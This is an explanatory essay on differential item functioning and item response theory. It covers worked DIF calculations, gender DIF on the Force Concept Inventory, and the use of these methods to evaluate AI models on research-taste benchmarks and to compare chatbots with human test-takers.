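For the practice of argument, a developer could write three versions of each item about the same collision and sensor readings. The first would ask only about the forces. The second would also ask which readings support the answer, and why. The third would ask about the forces and then ask students to describe the apparatus, with as much added reading and writing as the second. With 100 students on each version, a drop from 73% correct on one version to 50% on another would be more than three standard errors.

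Producing enough item versions is feasible. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* describes 612 mathematics items that researchers in Luxembourg generated with planned differences in cognitive demand and context. In data from 35,058 pupils, the planned cognitive demands were the main source of difficulty, though context mattered more in the early grades.

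But scores will almost certainly fall if students have to get an extra part right to earn the point. It is better to predict which students will lose the most points. Among students who do equally well on the plain versions, those who write poor arguments elsewhere should lose the most on the argument version, but no more than their classmates on the version about the apparatus. If everyone loses about the same amount, the argument version is a harder physics question, and its score provides no extra information about who can argue.

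## What differential item functioning can show about practices

If an item requires an argument, the students who lose the point should mostly be those who argue badly. A developer can check this for whole groups with an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF), which compares success on the item between groups who know the physics equally well but differ in how much they have practised arguing.

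Test developers normally use DIF to look for unfair items. They compare men with women, or native speakers with language learners, but the method works for any two sets of respondents, even people and chatbots.

A group can do better on an item simply because its members know more. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) distinguish this difference in ability, called impact, from DIF. They add that an item with DIF is not necessarily unfair, and that someone has to look at its content to decide.

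Men and women had significantly different total scores on the Homeostasis Concept Inventory, a test on how the body keeps its internal conditions steady. However, *Using DIF analysis to reveal potential equity gaps in conceptual assessments*, by Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, found no item with significant DIF.

### Calculating DIF

Suppose a school divides 400 students at random into two equal groups. For several weeks, one group practises arguing from evidence while the other studies the same physics without arguing. Everyone then takes a test with plain physics questions and an argument item. The untrained students are the reference group and the trained students are the focal group. The analyst splits the students into two levels, or strata, by their score on the plain questions, which is the matching variable.

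| Score on plain questions | Group | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Reference | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Lower | Focal | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| Upper | Reference | 70 | 30 | 2.33 |
| Upper | Focal | 84 | 16 | 5.25 |

The reference group's odds are 0.44 times the focal group's in both strata. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ(R₁F₀ / N) / Σ(R₀F₁ / N)

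R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference students in a stratum who got the item right and wrong, F₁ and F₀ are the same counts for the focal group, and N is the total number of students in the stratum. Here the numerator is (40 × 40 + 70 × 16) / 200 = 13.6 and the denominator is (60 × 60 + 30 × 84) / 200 = 30.6, so α is 13.6 / 30.6 = 0.44, where 1 would mean no DIF.

Analysts often convert α to the Educational Testing Service (ETS) delta scale by calculating −2.35 ln α. The result here is +1.91, and the plus sign means that the item favours the focal group. Absolute values below 1 count as negligible, those from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and larger ones as large. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives a stricter rule, under which a large value must also be significantly greater than 1. With 400 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.9. This interval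 includes 1, so the result narrowly fails the stricter rule on a two-sided test at the 5% level.

In this example, the focal group also did better overall, with 72% getting the item right compared with 55% of the reference group. Without random assignment, the reference group might do better overall even though focal students did better in both strata. If 90% of the focal students were in the lower stratum and 90% of the reference students were in the upper one, and each group's success rate within each stratum stayed the same, 62% of the focal group and 67% of the reference group would get the item right.

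Logistic regression is an alternative that can also detect an advantage that changes with ability:

logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

S is the matching score, here 0 for the lower stratum and 1 for the upper, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If β₃ is zero but β₂ is not, one group has the same advantage in log odds at every score, and the DIF is called uniform. If β₃ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. In the example, β₂ is 0.81 and β₃ is 0, so the DIF is uniform.

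Suppose that only 56 of the 100 focal students in the upper stratum had answered the item correctly. The trained students would then be 20 percentage points ahead in the lower stratum and 14 points behind in the upper. These differences nearly cancel in the Mantel-Haenszel calculation, which gives a negligible delta of +0.28. Logistic regression would detect this reversal, with a β₃ of −1.42.

Non-uniform DIF is quite likely for scientific practices, because students need some subject knowledge to construct an argument. If training helps only students who know the physics, its benefit should grow with the plain score, and β₃ should be above zero.

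### Why matched students might differ

Ackerman (1992) and Shealy and Stout (1993) explained DIF as the effect of a second ability. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, build on this account. With the symbols used earlier for a model with two abilities, it starts from

logit P = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

where θ₁ is the ability on which the analyst matches students and θ₂ is the second ability. The equation contains no term for group, so two students with the same θ₁ and θ₂ have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to. But an analyst who matches on θ₁ alone sees only the average over students with different values of θ₂. If the focal group's θ₂ is higher by D on average among matched students, the gap in log odds is roughly

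DIF ≈ a₂ × D

The approximation is exact if θ₂ does not vary within each matched group. Otherwise the averaging usually makes the gap somewhat smaller.

DIF therefore appears only when an item draws on the second ability and the matched groups differ in that ability. The 0.81 in the example could come from an item with a₂ = 0.81 and groups one unit apart in arguing, or from an item with a₂ = 1.62 and groups half a unit apart. To find how heavily the item depends on arguing, the researchers would have to estimate D separately, for instance by scoring arguments that the same students write elsewhere.

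Chen and colleagues call a second ability auxiliary if the item is meant to measure it, and a nuisance if it is not. In an item written to test argument, skill in arguing is auxiliary and reading speed is a nuisance. Both enter the equation in the same way, so the size of the DIF cannot show which of them caused it.

### Comparing students who were taught the practice

If researchers train one group in a practice, they have reason to expect the groups to differ in θ₂. Among students matched on their overall performance on the plain questions, the trained students should do better on the argument items but no better on any single plain question.

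The result depends on which items the analyst uses for matching. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items that follow the Rasch model. Suppose three are plain and two call for argument, and the focal group finds the argument items easier by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst assumes that the last item has no DIF, the focal group will seem 0.8 logits more able overall. The three plain items will then seem harder for that group by 0.8 logits and the other argument item by 0.2, and this description fits the responses as well as the first one does.

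In both descriptions, the argument items became easier for the focal group relative to the plain items. The analyst has to know what the items require and what the teachers taught before concluding that the training improved arguing, rather than that it improved physics knowledge in general and the group had an unexplained weakness on plain questions.

Some inventory developers already record what students have studied. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* describes a trial of 22 items with 239 Swiss secondary students. The developers recorded the students' prior instruction in mechanics, along with their gender and mother tongue. They regarded DIF as undesirable and excluded items that departed from the Rasch model. A developer who applied that rule when comparing trained and untrained students would discard an argument item that showed the intended DIF between the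 two groups.

In their work on quantum computing, Meyer and colleagues take the more useful view that DIF between students with different majors or previous courses could be informative about the construct and would not be evidence of a flaw. They plan to investigate this DIF. Still, students with different majors differ in what they know as well as in what they have practised, so comparing them would be less informative about practices than comparing students who differed only in their training.

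### How the comparison can mislead

The most serious mistake would be to match students on a score that already includes the practice. If the analyst uses a total score that includes the argument items, trained students will earn some of their points by arguing well, so they will tend to know less physics than untrained students with the same total. Some of the DIF on the argument items will then disappear, and the plain items will look unfairly hard for the trained group. If every item draws on knowledge and argument in the same ratio, as could be true of the integrated test that Kaldaras analysed, there will be no DIF at all, and the trained group will just seem more able.

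Analysts often try to clean the matching score by removing items with apparent DIF and repeating the analysis. This can work if most items are plain. On a test where most items require argument, the procedure could remove the plain ones and keep the argument items as the standard of comparison.

Even a score from plain questions alone is only a rough measure of knowledge. If the training in argument also taught some physics, a trained student with 8 right out of 15 will probably know slightly more than an untrained student with 8. The argument items would then favour the trained group even if they measured only physics. A longer set of plain questions would reduce this error. The plain questions should also cover the same topics as the argument items, because students who match on forces may still differ in what they know about energy.

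The groups may differ in something besides arguing, because several weeks of argument usually involve a lot of reading and writing, and students may also learn what a good answer is supposed to look like. Researchers can check for this by including the longer version that asks students to describe the apparatus. If the trained group also has an advantage on that version, the training probably improved their reading or writing. Random assignment removes other differences, such as one teacher being better than another, but only if the school assigns enough classes to each kind of teaching.

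Finally, the groups may be equally good at arguing, either because the training did not work or because the other group got just as much practice in another course. D is then zero, and even an item that depends heavily on argument will show no DIF, so the absence of DIF is not evidence that an item fails to measure a practice.

This limits what can be learned from inventories that have no DIF between the usual groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Martinková, 2018) reports that no item on the Homeostasis Concept Inventory had DIF by gender, ethnicity or English-learner status. That is reassuring about the fairness of the items, but it doesn't show whether any of them require scientific reasoning. A null result may also reflect a small sample. Martinková and colleagues note that methods based on item response theory need at least 500 respondents in each group to work well.

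### DIF on existing science tests

The best evidence on DIF in the Force Concept Inventory concerns gender. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (Traxler, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) analysed three samples. The largest contained 3,628 men and 1,088 women who had just finished a mechanics course. The men averaged 73% and the women 65%, although the women had slightly higher course grades where grades were available. Eight questions showed large DIF.

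| Question | Situation | Men correct | Women correct | ETS delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Drifting rocket | 77% | 45% | −2.70 |
| 12 | Cannonball shot off a cliff | 93% | 80% | −1.97 |
| 14 | Bowling ball falling from an aeroplane | 67% | 40% | −1.97 |
| 27 | Large box pushed across a floor | 77% | 53% | −1.87 |
| 21 | Drifting rocket | 47% | 23% | −1.86 |
| 22 | Drifting rocket | 58% | 34% | −1.61 |
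| 15 | Small car pushing a large truck | 60% | 66% | +1.77 |
| 9 | Puck after a kick | 80% | 84% | +1.89 |

*Questions with large DIF in the largest sample, from Traxler and colleagues. Negative values favour men.*

Removing the unfair questions halved the gap between men's and women's scores in this sample. But large DIF does not show that a question measures scientific practices. Only two FCI questions require any practice, so at least six of the eight questions with large DIF require none.

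Traxler and colleagues found no physical concept or prior experience that all the questions shared. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) confirms that their study could not identify the source of the unfairness. Three of the questions are about the same rocket, so that context may partly explain the unfairness.

Researchers can test that by changing the context. Traxler and colleagues report that McCullough and Meltzer compared 222 students' performance on the original FCI and on a version with situations they thought would be more familiar to women. Performance differed significantly on questions 14, 22, 23 and 29, the first three of which are in the table. In a similar study of people who were not physics students, the new contexts left women's performance unchanged and lowered men's. These experiments give better evidence about causes than the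 DIF statistics do, because the researchers changed the suspected feature themselves.

The car and truck are a less likely explanation for the result on question 15, because question 16 uses the same vehicles and has a delta of only +0.36. The car is speeding up in question 15 but moving steadily in question 16, so students can answer question 16 correctly by mistakenly assuming that the forces must balance. Perhaps women were more likely than men with the same total score to apply Newton's third law properly, and this difference was hidden on question 16. However, more than 90% of both groups answered question 16 correctly, which left little room for a difference to appear.

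The analysis also has the matching problem described above. Traxler and colleagues matched men and women on the total score, which includes the unfair questions. A woman who lost points on the rocket questions had to make them up elsewhere to match a man, and 20 of the 30 deltas favour women. Wallin and Huang describe a method that assumes the item with the median DIF has none. Applying it to these figures would lower every delta by roughly 0.4. The two questions with large DIF in favour of women would then fall below the threshold for large DIF, and question 6, whose delta is −1.43, would become the seventh with large DIF against women.

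Chiu compared boys and girls on the test of argument and content, and found significant DIF on one of the 39 items. Boys found this argumentation item 1.00 logit easier than girls did, after an adjustment for girls' higher average on the whole test. The right answer was "Both", but ten girls and only one boy chose "Kian", a difference Chiu could not explain.

The item's DIF may have been due to chance. The model had separate DIF terms for 36 items, so about two should be significant at the usual 5% level even if no item has DIF. The result is also weak evidence about whether argument items measure arguing, because Chiu matched students on their estimated argumentation ability when testing those items. If girls were generally better at arguing, the matching would have removed that advantage from the comparison.

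Another of Chiu's analyses is closer to the comparison of trained and untrained students. With grade and language background held constant, boys were 0.30 logits behind girls on argumentation but level with them on both kinds of content item. This would make sense if the argumentation items required a skill that the content items did not, and girls were ahead in that skill. But the gender gaps on argumentation and plain content items differ by only about 0.35 logits, with a standard error of perhaps 0.2, so the pattern could easily be noise. If it is real, the skill might be writing.

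General language skills are a less convincing explanation, because students once classified as English learners trailed those who spoke only English at home by 0.38 logits on argumentation and by 0.50 on content alone. The argumentation items did not seem to put them at an additional disadvantage.

### Tracing the source of DIF

Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics items written for US state tests, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics in the test's plan. These results suggest that content the test was supposed to include often causes DIF, although developers who find DIF usually suspect a fault in the item.

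The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variance in DIF, depending on which groups Maeda and Lu compared, and a word can predict DIF without causing it. Still, we would expect this result under the multidimensional account if groups differ in auxiliary abilities. A practice in the test plan could produce DIF in the same way. But we know from the plan that those topics were intended, and we would not have known it from the DIF values alone.

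Wording is also poor evidence of what respondents do. Computer-based tests can record clicks, typing and time spent, which researchers call process data, and these records can differ between people with the same score. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can give the same wrong answer when one followed a systematic but misguided strategy and the other clicked around with little effort.

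Chen and colleagues used such logs from 8,398 adults in 17 countries who had taken an international test of problem solving with computers. Twelve of the 13 items had DIF by age. In one item, people had to sort replies to a party invitation into email folders. The log-odds of success were 0.86 lower for older respondents than for younger ones with the same estimated skill, which is about −2.0 on the delta scale.

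To find the source, Chen and colleagues combined features of each person's actions into one number. They chose the weights so that adding the person's age group to a model that already included this number improved the fit as little as possible. For the email item, the part of this number unrelated to skill correlated at 0.61 with whether people had dragged and dropped anything. Of those who had, 74% got the item right, compared with 26% of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that older people may be less familiar with dragging and dropping, or may make more mistakes with it because the text is small and the folders are close together.

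This is plausible, but dragging an email into a folder is also the obvious way to do the task. Someone who never tried may not have understood what to do, or may have given up. Adding the number to the model also cut the information the item provided about problem-solving skill from 0.83 to 0.20, so the supposed nuisance seems to have included much of the skill the item was meant to measure.

Wallin and Huang warn that a recorded behaviour may not have caused a group difference, even if the difference shrinks after an analyst accounts for that behaviour. The record can also be ambiguous, since a quick answer may come from someone who is fluent, guessing or not trying.

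Process data would be more useful in an experiment designed around a particular practice. An argument item could hide the sensor readings until the student clicks a button, so that the log records who opened them before choosing a claim. If the trained group did better on the item but opened the readings no more often than the untrained group, they might have learned to recognise a well-phrased argument without checking it against the evidence. If they opened the readings more often, the developer would still need to hear some of them think aloud, because the log cannot show whether they used the readings.

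## Item response models fitted to AI systems

AI developers want to know whether models can do research, not just answer questions about it. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend partly on how much AI research the models can take over. Several groups have therefore built tests from tasks that resemble scientific practices, such as choosing an experiment or judging a research plan.

### Tests of research taste

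Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured what they call experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the tested model then decides what to try next. A run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. Its score is the quality of the final solution on test data that the tested model never sees.

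At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. By this definition, a model that needs 10 hours to match a result the expert reached in 20 has twice the expert's taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

Leaving the coding to a fixed second model usefully removes one source of construct-irrelevant variance. But the score depends only on the final solution and how soon the model reached it, so strength in one part of research can hide weakness in another. For example, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge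 that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. Fable 5.1 still scored about 1.7 times the baseline, though the interval around that figure includes 1.

The problems also come with a quick, reliable score to work towards, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' results fell by half or slightly more. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance.

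*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals. Each item shows two proposals for AI safety research, both written by a model, and asks which one an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. Accuracy among 19 models ranged from 41% to 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

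Nobody carried out the proposals, so a right answer means only that the model agreed with a researcher, who may have been wrong about which project would succeed. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question behind it, although the scoring guide told them not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. That would be worse than guessing, so it was probably applying a different standard from the researchers' on those pairs.

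The scores are not much help in identifying which models have better judgement. If 19 people answered 92 such items by tossing coins, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. Fable 5's result may still be more than luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Other tests of research taste found different weaknesses in the models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models came closer to the researchers in general direction than in concrete approach. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both results could be right, since the fields and human baselines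 differ, but a single score for "research taste" would hide the different weaknesses.

### Models in place of students

TasteVal has too few problems for an item response model, and most models score about as well as random guessing on TASTE. Researchers instead fit IRT to benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of items. The equations are the same as for students, but each row in the table of answers represents a model, and θ is that model's ability.

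One use of item response models is to shorten tests of AI systems. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) analysed the answers of about 100 AI models to two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects). They kept the half of the items that gave the most information about an average model, then checked whether that half ranked new models in the same order as the full test.

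On MGSM, scores on the items selected using the Rasch model had a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on the full test, but a random half of the items reached about 0.96. On MMLU, the Rasch selection typically reproduced the full test's ranking exactly, while a random half had a rank correlation of about 0.7. Items selected using the three-parameter model did no better than the random half. IRT can therefore greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but a more elaborate model may select worse items.

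IRT can also put models on a common scale across several benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for 114 models and then looked for departures from each model's overall level. Reward models, which are trained to rate other models' answers, did better than their average on items about which response is preferable and worse on mathematics. A single θ would have understated their performance on the preference items and overstated it on mathematics.

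Land and Bikel's main aim was to find items with wrong answer keys. They collected answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four about preferences between responses and three about factual questions or mathematics. The models dated from 2023 to 2026. They fitted a curve with four parameters:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, has the same role as in Wang and Bao's analysis of the FCI. The new parameter, d, is a ceiling, the chance that a very able model gives the answer in the key. It should be close to 1 for a sound item. If the key is wrong, weak models will sometimes match it by luck, while strong models will give the better answer and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted better.

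This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those in the analysis. As a check, another model, GPT-5.4, judged the answer keys. By its labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, leaving out items with no clear best answer. In one of them, the answer keyed as best was an account of Japanese business etiquette which claimed that women are expected to lead meetings. Among all the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Because there were far more unflagged items, the method seems to have missed about 40% of all faulty items.

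The audit is useful, but most of its success doesn't depend on the four-parameter curve. A simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, was 91.5% accurate over the same number of items. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other models, in which case its labels would make the method look more accurate than it is.

A more serious limitation for studying practices is that an item with a correct key can produce the same falling curve. Land and Bikel point out that this happens when weak models guess and stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, and that the answers alone are not enough to distinguish this from an error in the key. If a concept inventory item required a practice that current models lack, and models with more knowledge tended to choose one of its wrong options, the item would go to the top of the list of suspected errors even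 though it could be the best on the test.

### Who counts as a respondent

Educational researchers can usually say which population their students come from, such as ninth-graders in Alberta, but nobody has defined a population of AI models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. Dhar and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Land and Bikel used models ranging from 0.8 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems. In theory, the choice of models need not matter, because an item's difficulty and other parameters should be the same for every group. But that holds only if the same ability explains the answers in each group.

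Models that share training data also tend to share errors. Land and Bikel kept only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8 with each other, and they accept that the 114 that remained amount to fewer independent respondents. How many fewer depends on the correlation left over after allowing for ability and difficulty. Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and this leftover correlation is 0.5 within a family and zero between families. For estimating how hard an item is, the 100 models are worth only

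100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

independent ones.

Shared training can also violate local independence. If one family of models trained on a web page that answers two unrelated items, its members will tend to get both right, and an analyst may mistake the effect of that page for an ability that both items measure.

Running a model again doesn't add a respondent. If a model gets an item right in 65 of 100 runs, the researcher can estimate its chance of success well. But θ is the same in every run, so the researcher learns only that a(θ − b) is about 0.6 and cannot separate the item's slope from its difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem and accounted for this repetition by calculating uncertainty over problems first and runs second. Results often differed between problems by orders of magnitude, so writing more problems would be the best way to narrow the study's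 wide intervals.

Because a researcher can start a model afresh as often as necessary, repeated runs would also settle which of Borsboom and colleagues' two readings of a 65% chance of success is correct. They would show whether models of equal ability each succeed about 65 times in 100, or whether 65% of them always succeed and the rest never do.

Items that every model answers the same way give no information about differences between models. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of these items, or 8% of the total, most of which all the models got right. Such an item may still measure a practice in Borsboom's sense, just as a metre stick still measures rods that are all the same length. But the answers would look the same whether every model had carried out the practice or memorised the answer.

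### What the models' ability consists of

Even with an ideal sample of models, θ would be whatever the items have in common, and for AI systems an obvious candidate is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often reflect a model's number of parameters, because larger models do better on many tasks. Other researchers use scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves as models grow, to predict scores from size. Kearns objects that this approach ignores measurement error and fits the peculiarities of particular benchmarks.

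Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. An AI system's size affects a set of capabilities, which determine its scores, apart from measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size, and it fit the data better than the usual factor model on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

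Size complicates two standard kinds of validity evidence. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation between tests of different constructs. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.88 across models, each correlates at 0.81 with a test of factual recall, and all three correlate at 0.90 with size. The partial correlation between the reasoning tests, which removes the part due to size, is

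(0.88 − 0.90²) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for reasoning and recall gives zero, so they have nothing in common here except size. The original correlations of 0.88 and 0.81 are similar because most of the agreement between the two reasoning tests also comes from size.

However, larger models may do better on reasoning tests because they reason better. If so, adjusting for size removes part of the construct. Kearns's model avoids this by treating size as a cause of the capabilities.

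TasteVal has a similar problem with discriminant evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their results against an index of general capability, and two straight lines, one for models before December 2025 and one for later models, explained 95% of the variation. Designing experiments well may depend on general capability, or the problems may measure little besides general capability. On TASTE, by contrast, some of the strongest general models scored near chance. These scores provide little discriminant evidence, because scores near chance are mostly noise and would correlate weakly with anything.

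Many benchmark developers never make these comparisons. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmarks, 18.5% were about reasoning.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
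| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

*Selected results from Bean and colleagues.*

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. The figure for evidence of construct validity overstates the evidence, because it includes developers who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the shortage of statistical testing is too large to be a coding error.

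### The same items in other languages

If a model solves a mathematics problem by reasoning, the problem should be about as hard for it in German as in English, relative to the other problems. Dhar and colleagues tested this with a DIF analysis in which the same models answered different translations of each item. Ordinarily, a DIF analysis compares different people's answers to the same item.

To allow for some languages being harder overall, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as a baseline. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

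| Benchmark | Languages compared with English | Tested items with significant DIF, on average | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 10 | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 6 | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

*DIF relative to English, from Dhar and colleagues.*

Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points.

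These percentages leave out the items used as the standard of comparison. If none of those had DIF, the rates for the whole tests would be about 36% and 24%. Some of the significant results may be false positives, since the calculation treats related models as independent respondents. All the models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better in Swahili. These limitations are unlikely to eliminate an effect this large.

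If success on MGSM depended only on mathematical reasoning, translation might make every item harder, but it should not make some items much harder than others. Something else must affect the answers, such as vocabulary, a mistake in the translation, or a model's memory of the English version. DIF can't distinguish between these causes. It also doesn't show that the models fail to reason, because a person who is good at mathematics may still misread a problem in a second language, as the graduate students did with the FCI. But when a developer reports the score on one language version as a model's reasoning ability, that score also reflects how well the model handled that version's wording.

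The results for discrimination weaken claims about reasoning more than those for difficulty do. On MGSM, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for item difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason, because the estimates within each language agreed well when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in another language. If θ were the same reasoning ability in every language, the items that depend on it most in English should also depend on it most in the others.

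### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

They give two reasons why a score might lose its meaning. One is population mismatch. Test developers use the answers of a particular group of people to estimate how each item relates to a trait, and the relation may be different for models. The other is construct mismatch. Psychologists developed traits such as extraversion to describe human behaviour, and those traits may not describe how models differ from one another.

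Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must show measurement invariance before comparing people with models, a condition that fails if any item has DIF between the two groups. They doubt that it holds even between models. Their example is the original MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would raise a model's average considerably, but it would be absurd to call that an increase in general intelligence.

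One reply is that researchers can recalibrate the items on models. Land and Bikel did this, as did Dhar and colleagues, and none of their item parameters came from human test-takers. Sühr and colleagues' argument allows for this reply, because they object to applying an interpretation validated for humans to models without validating it again.

Recalibration corrects population mismatch, at least for the models in the sample, but not construct mismatch. Fitting a curve to models' answers on the truck-and-car item would show how hard the item is for them and how sharply it separates them, but not whether it separates them by their grasp of Newton's third law. The calibration would also soon be out of date. Sühr and colleagues point out that models change so fast that it may be impossible to define a stable population for calibrating a test.

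Researchers can do experiments on models that they cannot do on students, such as changing the order of the answer choices for the same model or giving several models the same extra training. They could use this control to run a better-controlled version of the school experiment on arguing from evidence. A researcher could make two identical copies of a model, train one to argue from sensor readings, and train the other on the same physics without the arguments. Both would then answer plain items and argument items.

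The copies would differ only in their training. If the trained copy improved only on the argument items, it might have learned the practice or, as with students, only how a good answer is worded. To find out which, the researcher could change the readings so that they supported a different claim and see whether the trained copy changed its answer. A single pair of copies would show only how one model responds to training, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment with models from several unrelated families.

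## Differential item functioning between AI systems and people

People and AI systems can take the same test, so an analyst can make people the reference group and AI systems the focal group. The calculation is the same as in a search for unfair items, but here the analyst expects the groups to find different questions hard and wants to know which ones. Chatbots and students with the same total score can have different strengths, so the analyst looks for items on which they succeed at different rates.

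### How equal totals conceal different strengths

Suppose a chemistry test has 20 items, five of which rely on a diagram. A chatbot answers 80% of the 15 text items correctly but can't read the diagrams and gets all five wrong, so it scores 12. A typical student with 12 points gets about 60% of each kind right. If the analyst matches the chatbot with students on total score, the diagram items will strongly favour students (60% to 0%) and the text items will favour the chatbot (80% to 60%).

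The chatbot's advantage on the text items comes from matching on a total score that includes the diagram items, the same problem as in the comparison of men and women on the FCI. *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research* calls this artificial DIF. An analyst who matched on the text items alone would find DIF only on the diagram items.

If all the items on a test are biased against a group, no score from that test can distinguish the bias from a real difference in ability, according to a chapter on Derek C. Briggs's website. Similarly, a chatbot that had memorised the whole answer key would show no DIF and would appear to be very good at chemistry. If it had memorised half the key, the other items would look unusually hard for it.

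AI systems can also differ from each other in this way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 8,911 pairs of models. In 41 pairs, the two models were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate, but these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the full set.

### Six chatbots on two tests

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first study to apply DIF to chatbots' test answers. They used two multiple-choice tests that include figures and formulas. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken to prepare for a final exam, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 respondents.

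Zeinfeld and colleagues tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They gave each chatbot the test as a PDF in 20 separate sessions, to simulate 20 students, and asked for a list of final answers each time. They then reduced the data to about one chatbot run for every ten people.

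For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues matched chatbots and people on the number of other items they answered correctly. They dropped people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range, then tested for DIF with two methods. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged an item if DIF was significant at the 5% level and one group's odds of answering correctly were at least 1.5 times the other's. Logistic regression flagged an item if uniform or non-uniform DIF was significant and if the group terms raised McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

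Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test.

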